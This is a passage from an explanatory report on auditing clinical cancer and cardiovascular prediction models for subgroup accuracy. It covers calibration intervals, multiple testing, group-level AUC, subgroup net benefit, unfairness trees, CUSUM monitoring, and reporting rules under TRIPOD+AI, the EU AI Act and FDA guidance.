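| 1,000 | 0.94 to 1.06 |

With 11 deaths, a perfect-looking ratio of 1.0 is compatible with a model that predicts nearly twice as many deaths as it should, and with one that predicts little more than half. For a margin of 10%, 1.96/√O has to equal 0.1, which gives O = 19.6², or about 384 deaths. At the death rate of Khatibi's youngest group, that takes about 2,200 women. For a model that predicts breast cancer in healthy women with a five-year risk of 2%, it takes about 19,000 women in each subgroup. (The formula assumes that the outcome is rare. When most patients die, the true interval is narrower.)

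A small group can be enough to detect a large error. In the Leiden test of PREDICT Breast, about 55 of the 97 women with five or more other illnesses died within five years, and the O/E ratio was 2.52. The formula gives an interval of roughly 1.9 to 3.3, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But if the ratio had been 1, the interval with 55 deaths would have been too wide to rule out an error of 20%.

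### Testing many groups

When there is no real difference, a test at the usual level has a 5% chance of a false positive. With k independent tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^k. That is 64% for 20 groups and 84% for the 36 groups in the Dutch comparison of PREDICT versions.

The worst-looking group will look worse than it is. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated in 20 groups, each with 25 expected deaths. The group with the most deaths will typically have about 35, an observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio of 1.4. A researcher who reports only that group, with an ordinary confidence interval, will report a weakness that doesn't exist.

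The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 groups, the threshold for each test is 0.25%, and the 1.96 in the formula becomes about 3.02. A 10% margin then requires more than 900 deaths per group instead of 384. Testing every possible group therefore makes it harder to detect moderate errors in the groups that matter.

Choosing groups beforehand keeps the number of tests small and known. It also stops researchers from moving an age boundary from 70 to 72 because the gap looks bigger there. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, recommend focusing on groupings with a known history of unequal health. In cancer, choosing age, comorbidity and treatment is equally justified on clinical grounds, because doctors already know that these change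 the risk of death.

### Ranking a group's members against everyone

The AUC within a group compares its members only with one another. That misses errors that matter when one threshold or one waiting list serves everybody. In 2026, Wang, Hong and colleagues, in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, proposed a group-level AUC:

gAUC(m) = P(predicted risk of i > predicted risk of j), where i has the outcome, j does not, and at least one of them belongs to group m

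The gCI is the equivalent measure for survival times. It and its counterpart need one value per group, whereas earlier cross-group measures needed one for every pairing of groups, or k² values for k groups.

Suppose group A has one patient who died, with a predicted risk of 20%, and one survivor, with 10%. Group B has one patient who died, with 60%, and one survivor, with 50%. The AUC within each group is a perfect 1. Three pairs count towards the gAUC of group A:

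- A's death against A's survivor (20% against 10%), which the model ranks correctly.
- B's death against A's survivor (60% against 10%), also correct.
- A's death against B's survivor (20% against 50%), which is wrong.

The gAUC is 2/3, or 0.67, for both groups because the two mixed pairs are the same. It reveals a mismatch between the groups but not which group has the wrong predictions. The O/E ratios show that it is group A, with a ratio of 1/0.3 = 3.3, compared with 1/1.1 = 0.9 in group B.

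Wang and colleagues tried the measures on PREVENT, an American equation for the risk of heart attack and stroke. They used the health records of 166,088 people, 2,934 of whom had a heart attack or stroke.

| Group | c-index within group | gCI | AUC within group | gAUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 0.777 | 0.765 | 0.772 | 0.790 |
| White | 0.776 | 0.767 | 0.773 | 0.789 |
| Asian | 0.769 | 0.840 | 0.785 | 0.710 |
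| Public insurance | 0.683 | 0.630 | 0.676 | 0.825 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the new measures expose gaps that the ordinary ones miss. But the new measures contradict each other. Of the three racial groups, the equation ranks Asian people most accurately by the gCI and least accurately by the gAUC. It ranks people with public insurance poorly by the gCI and well by the gAUC.

A possible reason is that in some mixed pairs the non-Asian person had the heart attack, and in others the Asian person did. An equation that gives Asian people lower risks than others will usually rank the first kind of pair correctly and will be wrong more often on the second. The gCI of 0.84 seems to be dominated by the first kind and the gAUC of 0.71 by the second, although both definitions include both kinds. Differences in length of follow-up might shift the balance, but a reversal this large suggests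 that one of the calculations counted pairs differently from its definition.

Mixed pairs also far outnumber the others. If a group makes up a tenth of the patients and events are equally common in every group, only one in 19 of the pairs that include a member of the group compares two members. Wang and colleagues warn that the estimates are very uncertain for small groups, even when the whole study is large, and that the measures do not capture calibration. The measures suit decisions about who gets a limited number of places, such as the extra support that Do and colleagues imagined for men after prostate surgery. The cross-group c-index in their study is the same quantity without the pairs within the group.

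### Net benefit in each group

Ordinary net benefit can show which of two models is better within a group, but it cannot compare groups. A policy of treating nobody scores 0 in every group, although it does far more harm where the disease is common. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues add the missing term:

subgroup net benefit = 1 − p + λ × net benefit

Here p is the share of the group who would get the outcome without treatment, and λ is the share of bad outcomes that the treatment prevents. A score of 1 means the disease does not burden the group at all, and 0 means everyone gets it and nobody is treated.

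Their main example is a model of type 2 diabetes risk for 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a British research database. Doctors would send anyone with a five-year risk above 15% to a diet and exercise programme, which prevents 58% of cases (λ = 0.58). The table gives scores per 10,000 people. Its last column, calculated from the published scores, compares each gain with a perfect model's gain, λ × p.

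| Ethnic group | Nobody treated | With the model | Gain | Share of the largest possible gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 | 15% |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 | 10% |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 | 6% |
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 | 6% |

For Asian participants, p is 6.2%, so the score without treatment is 1 − 0.062 = 0.938. The model's ordinary net benefit is about 0.0095, which adds 0.58 × 0.0095 ≈ 0.0055 to the score. The gap between Asian and White participants shrinks from 421 to 373 points.

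This model uses ethnicity as an input. A version without it underestimated risk in Asian participants and reduced their gain by 32 points, more than half of the total. This is relevant to the dispute over race in biopsy calculators because the loss from leaving ethnicity out is measured in the same units as the model's benefit.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues also tested sending a random 5% of people to the programme. This narrowed the gap between Asian and White participants by 25 points, but only by making both groups worse off. Anyone who judged policies by the gap alone would prefer it to doing nothing.

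The second example is a lung cancer model for 480,488 people. If the health service could scan only 3% of them, giving more of the scans to the poorest fifth of the population could raise that group's score by as much as 4.2 points per 10,000. This would lower the whole population's score by at most 0.8 points.

However, the gap between groups mostly reflects the disease. Even a perfect diabetes model would leave Asian participants about 180 points behind White participants, so a remaining gap does not show that a model is unfair. λ can also be hard to choose. For PREDICT Breast, it could come from the chemotherapy trials, at about 0.22. But a prostate biopsy prevents nothing by itself, so its λ would depend on every treatment decision that follows.

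### Checking for clinical explanations

A gap in accuracy between two groups may have a clinical cause. Gaur, Vitale and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening*, an audit of three models that estimate lung cancer risk, two of them neural networks that read CT scans. They used 5,911 scans from 3,492 American smokers and former smokers, and 581 of the scans were malignant.

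They first compared AUC, sensitivity and specificity between groups. Where they found a gap, they listed the recorded risk factors, such as smoking history, occupation and earlier illnesses, and kept the ten whose frequency differed most between the two groups. For each factor, they repeated the comparison separately in scans from people with it and people without it. If the gap persisted in either set of scans, they ruled the factor out as an explanation. If the gap shrank and lost statistical significance in both sets, the factor might explain it, and they then judged whether it was a legitimate clinical reason.

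The Sybil model had an AUC of 0.88 in women and 0.81 in men. Men had more often worked in hazardous jobs without a mask (34% against 13%), but this did not explain the gap. The AUC was 0.79 in both sexes among people who had done such work, but still 0.89 in women and 0.82 in men among everyone else. Sybil also did worse in thinner people, possibly because they had emphysema more often. Its AUC was low among people with emphysema, whether they were thinner (0.78) or heavier (0.81).

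This check can mislead when a subgroup has few cancers, as Sybil's results for height show. When Gaur and colleagues split the scans at 68 inches, the difference between the sexes lost significance in both height groups. But 76% of the men and only 6% of the women were taller than 68 inches, so the taller group probably contained about 15 of the 244 malignant scans from women. With so few, almost any gap would lose significance. Gaur and colleagues rejected height as an explanation anyway, because it has no strong link with lung cancer.

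The audit's most worrying result was a gap in sensitivity between White and Black participants. At a threshold that gave 90% specificity overall, one of the other models detected 69% of the malignant scans from White participants and 39% (11 of 28) of those from Black participants. A simple test gives a p-value of roughly 0.001. The audit made 126 comparisons of sensitivity and specificity, covering seven characteristics, three models and three thresholds, so a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0004. That is too strict because many of the comparisons overlap. The gap is probably real, but with only 28 malignant scans from Black participants, its size is very uncertain.

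Checking for confounders meant dividing the 28 scans further. Among people with high blood pressure, the model found 3 of 16 malignant scans from Black participants, compared with 65% of those from White participants. Gaur and colleagues conclude that the recorded factors do not explain the gap and that it is therefore unfair, but acknowledge having too few scans to examine several factors at once. An unrecorded factor could also be responsible, as hormone therapy might be in the American test of PREDICT Breast.

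### Searching for groups nobody named

Checking a model by age band and racial category may miss a weakness that affects, for example, only older women with small tumours and no radiotherapy. Neher and Wolfson designed an algorithm, which they call an unfairness tree, to find such subgroups. It works in four steps.

1. Sort the patients by one characteristic, such as age. Going from youngest to oldest, keep a running total of the share of all deaths and the share of all predicted deaths. Record the largest gap between the two totals.
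2. Reassign the outcomes and predictions to patients at random, keeping each outcome with its own prediction, and measure the gap again. Do this 500 times. The p-value is the share of the shuffled gaps that are at least as large as the real one.
3. Repeat for every characteristic, with a Bonferroni correction for their number, and choose the one with the smallest p-value. If none is significant, stop.
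4. Divide the patients at the value that gives the largest gap, then start again inside each part, to a maximum of five levels.

In symbols, for characteristic Z, outcomes Yᵢ and predicted risks sᵢ, the gap is

T = max over z of | Σ Yᵢ[Zᵢ ≤ z] / Σ Yᵢ − Σ sᵢ[Zᵢ ≤ z] / Σ sᵢ |

where the square bracket equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it is false. If women under 70 account for 50% of predicted deaths and 30% of actual ones, the gap at age 70 is 0.20. Because both totals are shares, a model that predicts 30% too few deaths in every group has no gap at all. Users still need the overall O/E ratio to catch that error.

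Neher and Wolfson also adjust for treatment, since an effective drug given to high-risk patients makes a correct model appear to overestimate their risk. They replace each patient's outcome with an estimate of the outcome under a reference treatment. That estimate is reliable only if the data include the factors that led doctors to choose the treatment. The PREDICT registries would not meet this condition because they have no measure of fitness.

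In simulations with 1,000 patients and a fair model, the algorithm raised a false alarm by splitting the patients in 4.8% of runs, close to the intended 5%. When the model overstated the odds by about 65% in patients with two particular characteristics, and by less in patients with only one of them, the algorithm identified a responsible characteristic in 92% of runs. When the overstatement was about 13%, it did so in 6% of runs, barely above its false-alarm rate.

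They then applied it to six models of death within 30 days of a heart attack, using 30,510 patients from a trial of clot-dissolving drugs. They built the models on 20% of the patients, searched for subgroups in 60% and kept 20% to check the findings. All six models had AUCs between 0.78 and 0.82 and good overall calibration, but the search found a group of 5,013 patients for whom one of the best models predicted too few deaths. These patients lived outside the United States, had waited longer for treatment and had no earlier cardiovascular disease. The same model predicted too many deaths in a group of 5,993 American patients. Most of the groups involved three or more characteristics. Many of the errors reappeared in the 20% kept for checking, more reliably in groups of at least 50 patients.

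The method controls false alarms at each split but not across the finished tree, and Neher and Wolfson describe their estimates of each group's error as exploratory. Anyone who finds a weak group this way should confirm it in new patients.

The tree can search only the characteristics recorded in the data. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, looked for groups without using any recorded characteristics. They studied a network that detects an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, using 223,228 images. A separate network, trained on ordinary photographs and captions, turned each X-ray into a list of numbers. A clustering algorithm then grouped images with similar numbers and similar predictions from the heart model. The team formed the groups on 22,263 images and measured accuracy on another 22,281, so a chance pattern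 in the first set could not create a gap in the second. They compared each group with all the other images, using a Bonferroni correction. To describe the groups, they tested which recorded characteristics were unusually common in each, limiting the expected share of false findings to 5%.

The 15 discovered groups had accuracies from 0.61 to 0.92, compared with about 0.80 to 0.95 for groups defined by age, sex, race, image type and other illnesses. Sensitivity ranged from 0.10 to 0.98. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that the method reveals larger gaps than conventional analysis.

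Some of that difference comes from the design. Because the clustering uses the heart model's own predictions, it can put most of the images that the model classifies as positive into one group. The worst group seems to be one of this kind. Its sensitivity was 0.98 and its specificity 0.02, so the model classified nearly every image in it as positive. Its accuracy of 0.61 therefore equals the share of its images that showed an enlarged heart, which is the model's PPV and can be calculated without clustering. A group made up mostly of negative predictions will likewise have low sensitivity.

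Another weak group contained many images of people with pacemakers, which suggests that the network had learned to associate pacemakers with enlarged hearts. The team retrained the network with GroupDRO, the method that Do and colleagues used on prostate cancer records, to improve its performance on this group. The average of sensitivity and specificity on 200 images labelled for pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. This increase is about one standard error for 200 images, so it may be due to chance. The groups changed when the researchers switched to a network trained on medical images, which found groups linked to lung disease and one of older patients. Several groups matched no recorded characteristic.

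Neither method appears to have been tested on a prostate or breast cancer model. The tree would suit PREDICT, whose registries record a few characteristics for many thousands of patients, but it requires a yes-or-no outcome for everyone and would first have to be adapted to patients whose follow-up ends early. Clustering would suit ArteraAI's biopsy slides or the mammograms that Mirai reads, where staining, the scanner or an implant might matter more than anything in the patient's record.

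### Monitoring after deployment

A model that passes every check can still fail later, when the patients or the equipment change. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (Kundu, Doo and colleagues, 2025) applies a control chart, which factories have long used to catch slow changes in quality, to software that looks for signs of existing cancer in mammograms. Its developers trained the software on 217,672 images from Emory University in Atlanta and counted an image as positive if a radiologist had rated it suspicious or worse. The software found 68% of the positive images, with an AUC of 0.945.

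Sensitivity fell with age and was significantly lower in women aged 80 or over than in women under 50. Among White women aged 80 or over, it was 51%. A separate threshold for the oldest women raised their sensitivity by 4.7 percentage points, but it remained well below the average. AUCs did not differ significantly by race, though a positive result was less often correct for African American women. The software was more sensitive in extremely dense breasts than in fatty ones. A second model, trained on a different collection with cancer itself as the target, showed the opposite pattern, with a sensitivity of 50% in fatty breasts and 42% in extremely dense ones. Its 90% sensitivity in women under 40 was based on only five positive images.

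The chart, called a CUSUM (cumulative sum), adds up small shortfalls until they become too large to be chance. After each batch i of images, the monitor calculates the batch's sensitivity mᵢ and updates a running total:

Sᵢ = min(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + mᵢ − μ + k)

Here μ is the normal sensitivity and k is an allowance for harmless variation. The alarm sounds when S falls below −h, which Kundu and colleagues set at four standard deviations of the batch results below zero. A matching total detects increases. Suppose μ is 0.68 and k is 0.06. A batch of 1,000 images contains about 34 positives, so the standard deviation is about 0.08 and h is 0.32. If sensitivity drops to 0.50, S falls by 0.12 per batch and reaches −0.36 at the third batch, which sets off the alarm. If sensitivity drops to 0.60, the alarm takes about 17 batches. A lasting drop of less than 0.06 will usually go unnoticed.

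Kundu and colleagues simulated 200 batches of 1,000 images. After the hundredth batch, they raised the share of a poorly served group by 30 percentage points.

| Added group | Share of the original images | False alarms | Batches before detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander women | 0.8% | 1 | 1 |
| Women of 80 or over | 4.6% | 4 | 2 |

Detection was fast, but the test raised the share of Pacific Islander patients from 1% to 31% all at once, which would not happen in a clinic. The researchers also tuned k for each group by simulation, which a hospital could not do for a change it had not foreseen.

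A more serious problem is that the chart tracks the software's sensitivity in all women together. It detects an influx of women for whom the software was already weak, but it would miss a new weakness in a small group. Women aged 80 or over account for 6.5% of the positive images. If sensitivity in this group fell by 30 percentage points, overall sensitivity would fall by only about 2 points, well within the allowance.

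A separate chart for each group would solve this, but the number of positive images again limits it. At Emory's rates, a chart for women of 80 or over would need about 15,500 images, from about 4,000 examinations, to collect the 34 positives in one ordinary batch. A chart for Pacific Islander women would need about 110,000 images from 29,000 examinations, and it could take several such batches to raise an alarm. Charts for many groups would also raise many false alarms, unless the hospital widened the limits and accepted slower detection.

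Monitoring a survival model takes even longer. A radiologist's rating is available within days, but the ten-year predictions of PREDICT Breast and PREDICT Prostate can only be checked after ten years of follow-up, and treatment will have changed by then. A hospital could chart O/E ratios for deaths within five years, but early errors may differ from later ones, as they did for Black women in the American test of PREDICT Breast.

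## What developers must report about subgroups

Doctors can find out whether a model is accurate for a particular group only if someone publishes results for that group. Most rules on publishing these results are voluntary. The legally binding ones cover only some products, and the European Union's rule will not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

### Checklists for researchers

TRIPOD+AI is the main checklist for papers that build or test a prediction model, whether the model is a simple formula or a neural network. It has 27 items (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024, *TRIPOD+AI statement*). Under item 23a, papers should give performance estimates with confidence intervals, "including for any key subgroups (eg, sociodemographic)". The 2015 checklist that TRIPOD+AI replaced did not include the part about subgroups.

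Authors decide which subgroups are "key" and which measures to use. Item 12e requires them to name their measures but lists discrimination, calibration and clinical utility only as examples, so a paper that reports only the AUC for each race would comply. The checklist's definition of fairness mentions age, race, sex and socioeconomic status, but not comorbidity or tumour grade. In their discussion, Collins and colleagues want data to cover people with different illnesses, but no item requires separate results for these groups.

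Authors should also state the number of participants and outcome events in each analysis (item 21), and describe any recalibration for a particular group (12f) and its results (24), which would help readers of a subgroup analysis. The separate checklist for abstracts has no subgroup item, so an abstract can follow it fully and still give results only for the whole cohort, as the abstract of the Kaiser Permanente mammogram study did.

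TRIPOD+AI is binding only where journals or funders require it, as its authors urge them to do. It is also not a test of quality. For example, the Swedish paper on PREDICT Prostate could have met item 23a by adding confidence intervals, even though it gave each error as a share of all men rather than of deaths.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for people who judge prediction model studies, such as reviewers and guideline writers. It has 16 questions about how researchers built a model and 18 about how they tested it, and none of them mentions subgroups. The closest are question 1.3, on whether the patients are representative, and question 4.7, on whether the researchers evaluated performance appropriately, for example with calibration, discrimination and net benefit. The tool's developers say that they embedded fairness throughout it, and the details are in its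 supplementary guidance.

The tool's main rating, "risk of bias", is easy to misread because "bias" here means a systematic error in the estimate of a model's accuracy. A low rating means readers can trust the reported accuracy, even if the model works badly for some patients. For example, the Leiden study of PREDICT Breast could get a low rating even though it found that the model greatly overestimates survival in women with several illnesses.

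A second rating, for applicability, is more useful to a doctor with a particular group in mind. It records whether a study's patients match the people the assessor wants to use the model for. Someone choosing a tool for frail women of 80 should rate the Italian trial data as a high concern, because it came from women healthy enough to join a trial.

The STANDING Together recommendations, published in 2025, are the most demanding. An international group of researchers, patients and regulators wrote the 29 recommendations, 18 for people who create health datasets and 11 for people who use the data to build or test AI. Data users should choose the groups at risk before the analysis. They should then report performance for each group with a measure of uncertainty, compare it with the overall result and with the other groups, and look for unexpected groups in which the model performs poorly. If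 they have no data on a group, they should explain why. They should also state what any poor performance means for patients and how they will manage the risk.

These groups can be based on any characteristic linked to health outcomes, including diagnoses and test results, so comorbidity and tumour grade qualify. Users should also check whether a dataset's limitations differ for people whose characteristic is unknown. This would have mattered in the British Columbia mammogram study, where race was missing for 43% of the women. The recommendations are voluntary, but regulators and funders can enforce them.

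### The EU AI Act

The AI Act makes some subgroup reporting a legal duty. Under Article 13(3)(b), the instructions for use of a high-risk AI system must include, "when appropriate", information on the system's performance for specific persons or groups. Most AI medical devices count as high-risk. The article does not specify a performance measure, so a provider might satisfy it by reporting an AUC for each group.

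Providers of medical devices do not yet have to comply with the duties for high-risk systems, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the European Parliament, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. The law firm Cooley lists medical devices among those products, for which the original start date was 2 August 2027.

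Medical technology associations wanted AI rules to apply to their products only through device law. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that the final text did not adopt this approach, so both sets of rules will apply. But the omnibus added Article 2(13), which lets the European Commission limit several duties, including those in Article 13, where device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these limits. It could therefore narrow the subgroup duty for cancer models before that duty takes effect, though the limits must not reduce the overall level of protection.

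Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the 2026 law clarifies this grace period. A company could start selling a mammogram risk model before August 2028 and continue to sell it without publishing subgroup results.

Developers who want to test a model by race need data on race, which European law treats as sensitive. The new Article 4a allows providers to use such data to find and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends, if that is sooner. This could be a problem for survival models, because a developer who recalibrates a ten-year model for one ethnic group needs to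 know years later which patients belonged to that group to see whether the correction worked.

Article 4a extends this permission to developers of AI systems that are not high-risk, but does not oblige them to look for bias.

### Rules in the United States

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance that recommends subgroup testing for AI devices and includes an example model card, a short public summary of a model's data and performance. FDA guidance is not binding, but the agency can ask for subgroup results when a company seeks authorisation. The FDA's summary for Clairity Breast gave results by race, age and breast density, which is more than most journal papers report, but it did not show whether the model overestimated or underestimated risk in each group.

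A separate federal rule covers health-record software that the government certifies. From January 2025, it required vendors that supply a predictive model with this software to tell users, among other things, whether the model uses race, sex or age as an input and how valid and fair its predictions were in test data. Vendors choose the measure of fairness, and they can state that results from tests on outside data are not available. In December 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services proposed removing these disclosure requirements.

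### Tools outside the rules

Moons and colleagues describe the use of prediction models as largely unregulated. No company has to write instructions for a formula printed in a journal or a clinical guideline, because the formula is not a product. Anyone can type it into a spreadsheet, and the original paper may be the only account of its accuracy.

American device law excludes some software that makes recommendations to doctors, provided that doctors can review the reasons for themselves and the software does not analyse medical images. ArteraAI and Clairity Breast analyse images, so they needed FDA authorisation, but most questionnaire models have not needed it. The health-record rule also does not cover calculators that doctors open in a web browser.

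European device law covers software intended for prediction or prognosis, including free calculators. The AI Act's high-risk duties are narrower. According to Taylor Wessing, they may not apply to some devices that manufacturers can certify themselves. It is also unclear whether a fixed survival equation such as PREDICT's counts as an AI system under the Act.

British device law also depends on a tool's purpose, not its price. NICE, which endorses PREDICT Prostate, expects companies to consider health inequalities and bias under its evidence framework for digital health products. The framework guides companies and buyers but is not law. NICE can have more influence through its clinical guidelines, where it can warn doctors about a tool's weaknesses, as it has done for PREDICT Breast.

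### Which subgroups researchers report

Liu and colleagues counted the characteristics examined in their review of 272 papers on fairness in medical AI.

| Characteristic | Papers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sex or gender | 153 | 56.3% |
| Race or ethnicity | 131 | 48.2% |
| Age | 85 | 31.3% |

Socioeconomic status, location and skin tone came next, followed by health status. The review does not list tumour grade, stage or treatment, and 25 papers did not specify any characteristics.

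Age therefore appears much less often than sex or race, although it changes the risk of almost every cancer outcome. But the review covers papers about fairness across all of medicine, so it cannot show how often researchers report subgroup results for cancer models. Researchers who validate a cancer model often report results by age, grade and stage without using the word fairness, as Vreven and colleagues did for PREDICT Breast. A search for fairness papers would miss many of these studies.

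Few of the fairness papers considered calibration, and few of the studies in the 2026 review of mammogram models reported it. A direct count for cancer models would need a consistent way to score papers. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides a system for scoring how completely a paper follows the checklist, which researchers could also use to compare fields. Item 23a does not specify which performance measure to report, so the count would also have to record whether each paper gave calibration by group or only an AUC.

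### A package insert for prediction models

Roller and colleagues propose that every medical model should come with a leaflet like the one in a box of medicine. It would report performance by subgroup, describe the patients in the training data and warn about groups that were probably under-represented. Doctors could then decide when to trust or override a prediction. Roller and colleagues accept that equal performance in every group may be impossible, and that a flawed model with clear warnings can still help where doctors have no other tool.

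For example, NICE's 2018 guideline on early breast cancer told doctors that PREDICT was less accurate for women under 30 with ER-positive tumours, women aged 70 or over, and women with tumours larger than 5 cm. It also warned that some ethnic groups might have been under-represented in the validation.

Earlier and later tests found errors in the groups named in those warnings, but a doctor cannot tell from "less accurate" whether a prediction is too high or too low. Version 2 predicted too many deaths among ER-positive women in their twenties and those with large tumours, while version 3.1 predicted too few among Dutch women aged 70 or over, so the predictions would need correcting in opposite directions.

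A more useful leaflet would give the size and direction of the error. For example, it could include that 66 of every 100 older women with three other illnesses were alive after five years in the Dutch test, compared with a PREDICT estimate of 80. But patients belong to several groups at once, and a doctor can't correct for this by multiplying the separate errors. In the Leiden data, the O/E ratio was 1.43 for women aged 85 or over and 1.71 for women with three other illnesses. Multiplying a predicted 37% risk of death by both ratios would give 90%, which counts part of the same error twice because the oldest women tend to have more illnesses.

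A developer with enough data can estimate the joint effect of age and illness and build it into the tool. This supports the main objection to the proposal, which is that developers may publish a weakness instead of fixing it. Roller and colleagues raise this objection themselves. Clairity Breast is a possible example. Its highest scores were too high for women without a current cancer, and the company added a warning to the label but left the scores unchanged.

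The company has a reasonable defence, since the high scores were accurate when the count included existing cancers. Lowering all of them would have made them too low by that count. A separate score for women whose mammogram a radiologist has read as clear would avoid both errors, but it would need its own validation.

Setting a limit in advance does not guarantee that developers will fix a model either. The Clairity study set a maximum calibration error, and the FDA authorised the product although it could not confirm that four groups met the limit. A limit would have more effect if exceeding it obliged the developer to recalibrate the model or advise against using it in that group. Article 10 of the AI Act goes beyond disclosure by requiring providers of high-risk systems to look for bias in their data and correct it. However, that duty starts on the same date as Article 13, and the Commission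 can likewise limit it for medical devices.

Recalibration is often the easiest way to repair a published calculator, but fairness researchers seldom study repairs of this type. In the review by Liu and colleagues, 163 papers tried to reduce bias. Of these, 121 changed how the model learned, and only 15 adjusted the outputs of a finished model, as recalibration does.

### Whether doctors act on warnings

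A leaflet helps patients only if doctors change their decisions because of it. Liu and colleagues found few papers on fairness at the point where doctors use a model.

The closest evidence is a randomised experiment on explanations of AI predictions, which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023. They asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. A deliberately biased model, which for example overpredicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points. Some clinicians also saw an image highlighting the parts of the X-ray behind each prediction, which could have exposed the bias. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference from clinicians who saw no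 image could have been due to chance.

These clinicians had to spot the bias themselves. A leaflet with a direct warning, such as "this model overpredicts pneumonia in patients over 80", might work better, and researchers could test it with the same design. Until they do, the experiment is a reason to correct the prediction itself rather than rely on doctors to do so.

### What a subgroup table should contain

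The Dutch study of PREDICT version 2.2 in women under 40, by Wang, Broeks and colleagues, has enough data for a worked example with death within ten years as the outcome. The death counts, the intervals and the net benefits for ER-negative tumours are estimates calculated from the published figures.

| | ER-positive | ER-negative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 1,614 | 650 |
| Observed deaths | 334 | 158 |
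| Expected deaths | 230 | 140 |
| O/E (95% interval) | 1.45 (1.30–1.61) | 1.13 (0.97–1.32) |
| AUC (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.66–0.72) | 0.56 (0.51–0.61) |
| Risk threshold for chemotherapy | 12% | 8% |
| Net benefit per 1,000 women, using PREDICT | 101 | About 177 |
| Net benefit per 1,000 women, treating everyone | 98 | About 177 |

If the study had reported only AUCs, the tool would seem to perform worse for women with ER-negative tumours. The O/E ratios show a larger error in ER-positive disease, where PREDICT underestimated deaths by about 100. In both groups, the net benefit of using the tool was hardly higher than that of giving chemotherapy to everyone. Net benefits are comparable only within a column, because the two groups have different death rates and thresholds.

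The table should include the numbers of observed and expected deaths so that readers can check the ratio and see how much evidence supports it. The small breast cancer model had 11 deaths among women in their forties, and that count alone would have been enough reason for readers not to rely on the result.

The table should cover age, comorbidity, grade, stage, treatment and race, and include patients for whom any of these is unknown. Survival models need separate figures for deaths from the cancer and deaths from other causes, since errors in the two can cancel out. TRIPOD+AI allows authors to put results in supplementary material, which may be necessary for a table this long. Developers should choose the groups before they see the results and include small groups, with their wide intervals, so that readers can combine the figures with data from other studies.
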